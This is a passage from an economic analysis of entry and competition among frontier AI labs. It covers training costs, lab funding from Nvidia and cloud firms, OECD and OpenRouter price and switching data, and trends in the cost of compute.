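DeepSeek is the usual example of cheap entry because its technical report on V3 gave a training cost of $5.576 million. DeepSeek calculated this by multiplying 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. It said the figure covered only V3's official training and excluded earlier research and experiments on the model's design and data. The figure also leaves out salaries and the price of the chips, which DeepSeek did not rent. At an assumed $30,000 each, the 2,048 chips would have cost about $61 million to buy, eleven times the reported figure, and that still excludes the other costs of a lab able to design the model. DeepSeek later put the cost of the extra training that turned V3 into R1 at about $294,000, again excluding research.

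The quoted cost of the final training run still indicates roughly what a follower that already knows the design would pay to repeat the run, which is the cost that matters for Goldstein and Salib's fast followers. It is a much weaker guide to how much a new lab must sink into finding its own design.

DeepSeek also stopped relying on High-Flyer alone. *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reports that it closed its first outside round, of about 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion), in June 2026. Liang put in around 20 billion yuan (about $3 billion) himself, which should let him keep control. DeepSeek reportedly raised another $15 billion in October. It is therefore independent of the big cloud companies, but that independence depended first on a hedge fund's profits and then on its founder's wealth.

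xAI had no hyperscaler behind it either. It raised most of its money from private funds, and Nvidia, Tesla and SpaceX also invested. Few founders have companies like Tesla and SpaceX to draw on, so xAI's funding says little about what an ordinary entrant could raise.

Safe Superintelligence began with venture money, and Alphabet and Nvidia were among its investors by April 2025. In July 2026 Nvidia made another investment, which the lab called "substantial" without giving a figure. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reports that the lab expects the money to increase its compute tenfold within a year. Before that investment, investors had valued the lab at $32 billion although it had no revenue.

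In March, Thinking Machines Lab (2026) announced an investment from Nvidia and a plan to deploy at least a gigawatt of Nvidia's systems. In September, *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* (Dina, 2026) described talks to raise a further $5 billion to $6 billion, about half of it from Nvidia. The information came from Andreessen Horowitz's briefing to its own investors, not from the lab. The round was still under discussion on 6 November, according to *前OpenAI CTO推新模型* (Sun, 2026), a Chinese news report citing Business Insider.

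Even if the round closes, it would pay for only a fraction of the planned hardware. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, estimated in 2025 that a gigawatt of AI data centre costs $50 billion to $60 billion. Thinking Machines would have to lease most of the capacity or find someone else to finance it, and a landlord or lender would want some assurance that the lab could pay. Besides supplying cash, Nvidia's backing probably helps provide that assurance.

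### Renting from a rival

Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on computing capacity from SpaceX, which owns xAI. Zinner reports that the rent will reach about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected to happen in December 2026. Either company can cancel on 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027. After that, leaving would cost Anthropic about three months' rent, or $9.3 billion, rather than the full $120.5 billion.

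Such rent keeps xAI's data centres from being entirely a sunk cost, but chips age quickly, so even a lab that finds a tenant recovers only part of what it paid. How much it recovers depends on why it wanted to leave the market. If incumbents drove it out by cutting prices, people would probably use AI more, which would keep up demand for compute and let the lab lease out its chips on good terms. If customers lost interest in AI, every lab would have spare chips and the rent would collapse. The SpaceX contract is therefore stronger evidence that hit-and-run entry is possible in a boom than in a slump.

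Renting from a competitor also gives each side leverage over the other. SpaceX could reclaim the capacity for its own models, leaving Anthropic 90 days to find a replacement. But SpaceX would lose a large source of income, since Cape Fear Advisors put the contract's yearly value at 63% of SpaceX's revenue. SpaceX may also hesitate to enter a price war that would weaken its largest tenant. Newcomers may not get the same flexible terms. A lab without Anthropic's revenue would have to outbid it for the same chips or persuade SpaceX to accept a less reliable payer.

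### Do suppliers hold newcomers back?

In *Old Moats for New Models*, Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj do not expect patents or secrecy to keep newcomers out for long, so cheap imitation is consistent with their argument. Their list of complementary assets starts with compute and the capacity to serve models to customers. It also includes non-public training data, information from a large user base, safety procedures, and the setting of benchmarks. Incumbents that control these assets can confine newcomers to building applications on other companies' models.

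Anthropic's history counts against a literal reading of Azoulay and colleagues' theory. Anthropic builds frontier models, and the companies that might have rationed its compute competed to sell it more. It buys from Google, Amazon and Microsoft, and has committed about $11.6 billion to Akamai, a smaller cloud company. No single supplier could have stopped Anthropic by refusing to sell to it unless the others refused too. Azoulay and colleagues can answer that the incumbents did not need to ration compute because they could take a share of the newcomer's profits through equity and cloud contracts. That answer makes the theory harder to refute, but it means abandoning the prediction that newcomers will stay in subordinate roles. It also leaves open whether the hyperscalers would compete as eagerly to fund the next lab as they did to supply one that already had billions in revenue.

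Flapping Airplanes, a San Francisco lab founded in late 2025, raised $1 billion in October without a product (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B*). The venture firms Index and Lux led the round, but Nvidia and Alphabet's venture arm, GV, are also investors. The lab is working on ways to train models with less data and compute, and plans to sell that technology to other AI companies. If it succeeds, it could make entry cheaper for others, but it isn't trying to take customers from the leaders.

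Nvidia has invested in five of the six labs, and its interests differ from those of a hyperscaler with its own frontier models. Every lab needs chips, so Nvidia gains when there are more labs and when cheaper models lead people to use more compute. Google also gains from selling compute, but it loses if the labs it supplies take business from Gemini. Nvidia's investments are therefore more likely than Google's to push model prices down. If model prices fell while chips stayed expensive, competition among labs would shift profits to their chip supplier instead of eliminating them.

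Funding from suppliers also makes many labs depend on the finances of a few companies. Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (November 2026) that the Bank had called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that stress in one area could spread. If a supplier's sales fell, it would have less to invest in labs just as the labs became less able to pay it. Potential entrants would then lose funding at the same time, and incumbents would have less reason to keep prices low to deter them.

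Some contracts link a lab's funding to its sales. Google has offered Anthropic up to $20 billion more, but can defer part of it if Anthropic misses revenue targets. A price cut by rivals, including Google, could therefore reduce both Anthropic's revenue and its funding. Anthropic says it has always exceeded the targets, and since its public offering it hardly needs the money. A younger lab on similar terms could lose its funding during a price war.

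## Market data: turnover at the frontier, prices and the rising cost of entry

In September 2023, Vipra and Korinek described OpenAI as the clear market leader and expected intense competition only among models behind the frontier. Fourteen months later, in *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) called competition among the leaders fierce, though they still worried about the future. They counted 16 labs with models that ranked above the original GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena. The top models were so similar that visitors to the site would have preferred OpenAI's best model to the fourth-ranked one, from Anthropic, only 57.7% of the time.

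GPT-4 was 20 months old by then, so the count measures how many labs could reach an earlier frontier, not the current one. Customers also switched more slowly than the rankings changed, and OpenAI kept a large lead in users and revenue.

Korinek and Vipra noted that, according to many observers, the leading labs' prices barely covered the cost of running their models. They compared this to Bertrand competition, the kind of price war that keeps entrants out in Stiglitz's model, yet labs kept entering. They explain this by pointing to the history of digital platforms, where rivals lost money for years because each hoped to be the survivor that would collect monopoly profits. If AI follows the same course, we should expect many entrants and very low prices before a few firms come to dominate the market. The count of 16 labs therefore doesn't refute the forecast of concentration.

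Korinek and Vipra's reasons for that forecast are not equally strong. They already thought network effects were weak, since a ChatGPT user gains little when other people join. User data helps a lab improve its models but isn't the main source of quality. The argument from scale holds only if the cost of a frontier model grows faster than the market, which would then support fewer labs, and they did not claim to know which would grow faster.

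Their argument about AI that speeds up AI research has become more pressing. A lab with better models in-house can build the next model sooner, so its lead could grow with each generation. In 2024 they cited Google's statement that AI wrote more than a quarter of its new code. By October 2026, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, was doubling roughly every month, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

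This widens the gap between labs only if the leader's in-house tools are well ahead of what rivals can buy or build. If every lab can rent the best coding agent, they all speed up. Limits on access therefore matter. The OECD policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* (June 2026) gives the example of Anthropic's Mythos models, which the company at first released only to selected firms for cybersecurity reasons. So far no lab has pulled away from the others in this way, and Anthropic and OpenAI were still almost level in late October.

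### The OECD's price and quality frontier

The OECD's main evidence of competition is a measure it calls the AI Economic Frontier. Each month, its economists use a weighted index of common benchmarks to score the language models sold through cloud services. A model is on the frontier if no other model is at least as good at a lower price per token.

Suppose model A scores 60 and costs $10 per million tokens, model B scores 40 and costs $1, and model C scores 38 and costs $2. A and B are on the OECD's frontier, even though B scores 20 points below A, the most capable model. C is not, because B scores higher and costs less. A fourth model that matched A's score but cost $11 would also be off the frontier, because A is cheaper.

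The number of developers on this frontier rose from two to eight in three years. More companies therefore offer the best deal at some level of quality, but one or two labs may still have had the most capable model throughout. *Developments in Artificial Intelligence markets* (André, Bétin and colleagues, 2025), the work behind the brief, argues for including cheap models because many users would rather pay a tenth as much for one that is good enough. It found that better and cheaper models replaced 30% of those on the frontier every month, so a model stays there for a little over three months on average.

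The number of companies developing language models grew from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026, and the number of models on offer from 22 to 453. Over the same 27 months, the OECD's index of quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80%, which is a fall of about half each year.

The OECD does not conclude that the market is safe from competition problems. AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, use far more tokens per task than chatbots, so a customer's bill can rise while the price per token falls. Companies that own cloud services, models and office software can bundle them and make it hard for customers to switch, which weakens contestability even if model prices keep falling. Data on market shares is scarce, so the OECD has to infer competitive pressure from prices and quality.

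### How customers switch

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, had data on what customers actually used. They studied OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to hundreds of models through one connection, and Microsoft's cloud, Azure. (Two of the four economists work at Microsoft and another is affiliated with Amazon.)

The ten leading models on OpenRouter in December 2025 had about 60% of usage, and none of them existed in February. Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share at some point during 2025. Anthropic's share peaked at 50% early in the year, and Google's passed 40% by the middle of it. But OpenRouter is designed to make switching easy, and its customers are disproportionately startups that build apps, so turnover in the wider market is probably slower.

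Turnover among models also makes the rivalry between labs look stronger than it is. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude Sonnet, the new model took most of its usage from older versions of Sonnet and little from other companies' models.

In the Azure data, the share of firms using more than one model in a given month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to 50% in mid-2025. Most of these firms still concentrated over 90% of their usage on a single model, which suggests that they were trying out alternatives more than relying on them. Trying alternatives makes it easier to switch later, so it puts some pressure on the main supplier, though less than if firms split their usage more evenly.

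The number of companies with models on OpenRouter nearly doubled in 2025, from 43 to 85. Almost all the newcomers offered open-weight models. The number of companies that kept their weights private stayed at ten from April onwards.

Prices of closed models rarely change. Demirer and colleagues found price changes in 0.9% of usage-weighted weekly observations for closed models and 10.5% for open-weight ones. Labs with closed models tend to keep a model's launch price throughout its life and charge about the same for its successor, as Anthropic did with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet. Airlines responded to the threat from Southwest by cutting fares, whereas these labs offer better models at the same price. Customers benefit either way, but a response to entry is harder to distinguish from ordinary product development when it comes as higher quality.

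Open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models with the same benchmark scores. Yet they had only about a quarter of usage in December 2025, down from 45% in August. If every open-weight token cost a tenth as much as a closed one, that quarter of usage would account for about 3% of spending. Perhaps the benchmarks miss real differences in quality, or customers care about privacy, support and reputation. Either way, an entrant that matches the leaders on benchmarks can't expect to match them in the market, though in Baumol's theory it could.

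The market for hosting open-weight models is closer to contestable. Any company with enough chips can download such a model and sell access to it. Some models had more than 20 hosts, and the number of companies selling access to models on OpenRouter rose from 27 in November 2024 to 90 in December 2025. Prices for the same model still differed widely between hosts, and speed and reliability explained only part of the difference.

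Demand for models behind the frontier is also high. Nine-tenths of the tokens on OpenRouter came from models that scored about 0.6 or less on an index where the best scored above 0.7. This supports Goldstein and Salib's assumption that many customers will accept a model from a fast follower. But some of that demand brings in little revenue per token. Customers who wanted translations used the weakest models on average and paid $0.17 per million input tokens, compared with $1.40 for search-engine optimisation.

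### The cost of the next model

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The performance of AI chips per dollar has risen only 49% a year since 2023. Dividing 5 by 1.49 implies that training costs rise about 3.4-fold a year, close to Epoch AI's own estimate of 3.5-fold. At that pace, a lab that enters three years after another pays about 43 times as much for a frontier training run. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues had estimated that costs grew 2.4-fold a year since 2016, counting only hardware and energy for the final run.

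Labs also need compute for experiments and for serving customers. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. An entrant would not have to match all of that, because much of it goes to serving customers the entrant does not yet have.

The five largest US technology firms spent $400 billion on capital investment in 2025, and the OECD cites a forecast of $660 billion for 2026. This money pays for data centres, and the firms rent much of that capacity to others, including new labs. The totals therefore do not measure the cost of entry, but they suggest how much capacity the richest incumbents could devote to training.

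Meanwhile, older capabilities are getting much cheaper. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, tracked the cheapest way to reach fixed scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. The cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. The main example in Roodman and Bye (2026), *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, is a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of doctoral-level science, which cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. That drop of roughly 700-fold is far more than the 47-fold or so that the average trend would have given. Rates also vary a great deal from test to test. *The Price of Progress* cites earlier estimates of 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.23-fold on another.

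| Measure | Change per year | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score | Falls 13-fold | Roodman |
| Quality-adjusted price per token | Falls by about half | OECD |
| Chip performance per dollar | Rises 1.49-fold | Epoch AI |
| Compute for training a frontier model | Rises fivefold | Epoch AI |
| Cost of training a frontier model | Rises 3.5-fold | Epoch AI |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | Rises fourfold | Epoch AI |

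The falling and rising figures do not conflict, because they measure different things. Roodman's figure is the cost of running a model that reaches a fixed score. Once one lab has reached it, engineers find smaller models that do as well with less computation, and newer chips run those models more cheaply. The cost of training a frontier model rises because the frontier itself moves, and labs have moved it largely by using more compute. If a frontier training run costs $1 billion this year, next year's costs $3.5 billion on these trends, while running a model as good as this year's best costs a thirteenth as much. (The OECD's index falls more slowly than Roodman's measure partly because it aggregates prices per token across many models, while Roodman follows the cheapest way to get a given result.)

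For a fast follower, the effect depends on how late it arrives. Epoch AI found in October that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind closed models in cybersecurity skills, close to the six months that Goldstein and Salib assume. The gap in general ability, as measured by the Artificial Analysis index, shrank by more than half on 4 November, when Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) ranks that model first among open-weight models.

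At a 13-fold yearly decline, the price of a given capability drops to about 28% of its starting level in six months. The hypothetical follower that sank $0.15 billion expected to earn $0.2 billion in half a year at the leader's rate. If its earnings shrank in line with the price, it would earn less than $0.06 billion and lose money. Its running costs would also have fallen, and lower prices might bring more customers, so the loss isn't certain. But while cheap imitation makes entry easier, falling prices can make it less profitable. Tabarrok (2026) argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that open-weight models threaten the leading labs less than they appear to, because those labs keep cutting the cost of older capabilities themselves.

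### Entry, technical progress or subsidy

Shrinking profit margins can explain only a little of a fall this steep. If labs had been earning a gross margin of 70% and competition eliminated it, prices would drop to 30% of their former level, and this could happen only once. A 13-fold fall each year for three years cuts the price by a factor of about 2,200, so nearly all of the fall has to come from lower costs. Competition may still have pushed labs to look harder for savings and pass more of them on to customers.

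Some labs' prices are below average cost. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026) that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. It spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue, and investors paid the difference. The threat of entry cannot keep prices below cost for long, so such losses fit better with a race to be the survivor in Korinek and Vipra's shake-out.

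OpenAI's expenses include research on models it has yet to sell, so the loss doesn't prove that it sells answers for less than they cost to produce. A fast-growing lab can lose money even when its investments pay off. Suppose a lab spends $10 billion one year and $30 billion the next, and every dollar brings in $1.50 of revenue a year later. In the second year it takes in $15 billion and reports a loss of $15 billion. This defence works only if revenue keeps growing, and Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's annualised revenue had stayed at about $50 billion for two months. OpenAI says it is growing rapidly.

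Anthropic's accounts suggest that subsidy is a poor explanation for low prices across the whole market. Anthropic competes with OpenAI for many of the same customers, yet by the time of its public offering it had used only about $10 billion of investors' money in total, less than OpenAI lost in that one quarter. At least one leader can therefore nearly cover its costs at current prices. Technical progress explains most of the fall in prices, and investors' money partly explains why prices are low at particular labs. The effect of entry is the hardest to measure, because nobody has compared AI prices before and after a credible threat of entry, as Goolsbee and Syverson did for airlines.

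### What optimists and sceptics rely on

Economists who think the market is open point to customers' freedom to switch models. Asoni, Farronato and colleagues surveyed 323 business leaders in May 2025 and found that the vast majority of the leaders' organisations used several AI models at once (*Is GenAI Heading for a Tech Monopoly?*, Harvard Business School AI Institute). They add that AI models lack the network effects that protected Facebook. Every answer costs money to produce, so an incumbent can't easily shut out rivals by giving its product away, and an entrant can compete on price. Three of the four researchers work for Charles River Associates, a consultancy that advises companies in competition cases, and large technology firms have an interest in the conclusion that the market is open.

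The Azure records weaken the survey evidence. A business leader may truthfully report that the company uses four models even when one of them accounts for more than 90% of its use. Turnover on OpenRouter is better evidence for the optimists because it shows that many customers switch when a better model appears, at least where switching is easy.

Sceptics point to the concentration of suppliers. The three largest cloud companies had 74% of the world cloud market in 2023 and Nvidia had 90% of the market for graphics chips, according to figures that the OECD cites. The OECD fears a repeat of search engines and social media, where early competition gave way to lasting dominance. But concentrated suppliers do not necessarily shut out entrants. Anthropic, for example, has contracts with all three cloud companies.

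It is uncertain how long the cloud companies can keep adding capacity at this rate. In June, Epoch AI projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations by the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings to keep building at the same pace. If lenders became wary, the cloud companies might cut back on new capacity, and a lab without long-term contracts would have trouble finding affordable compute.
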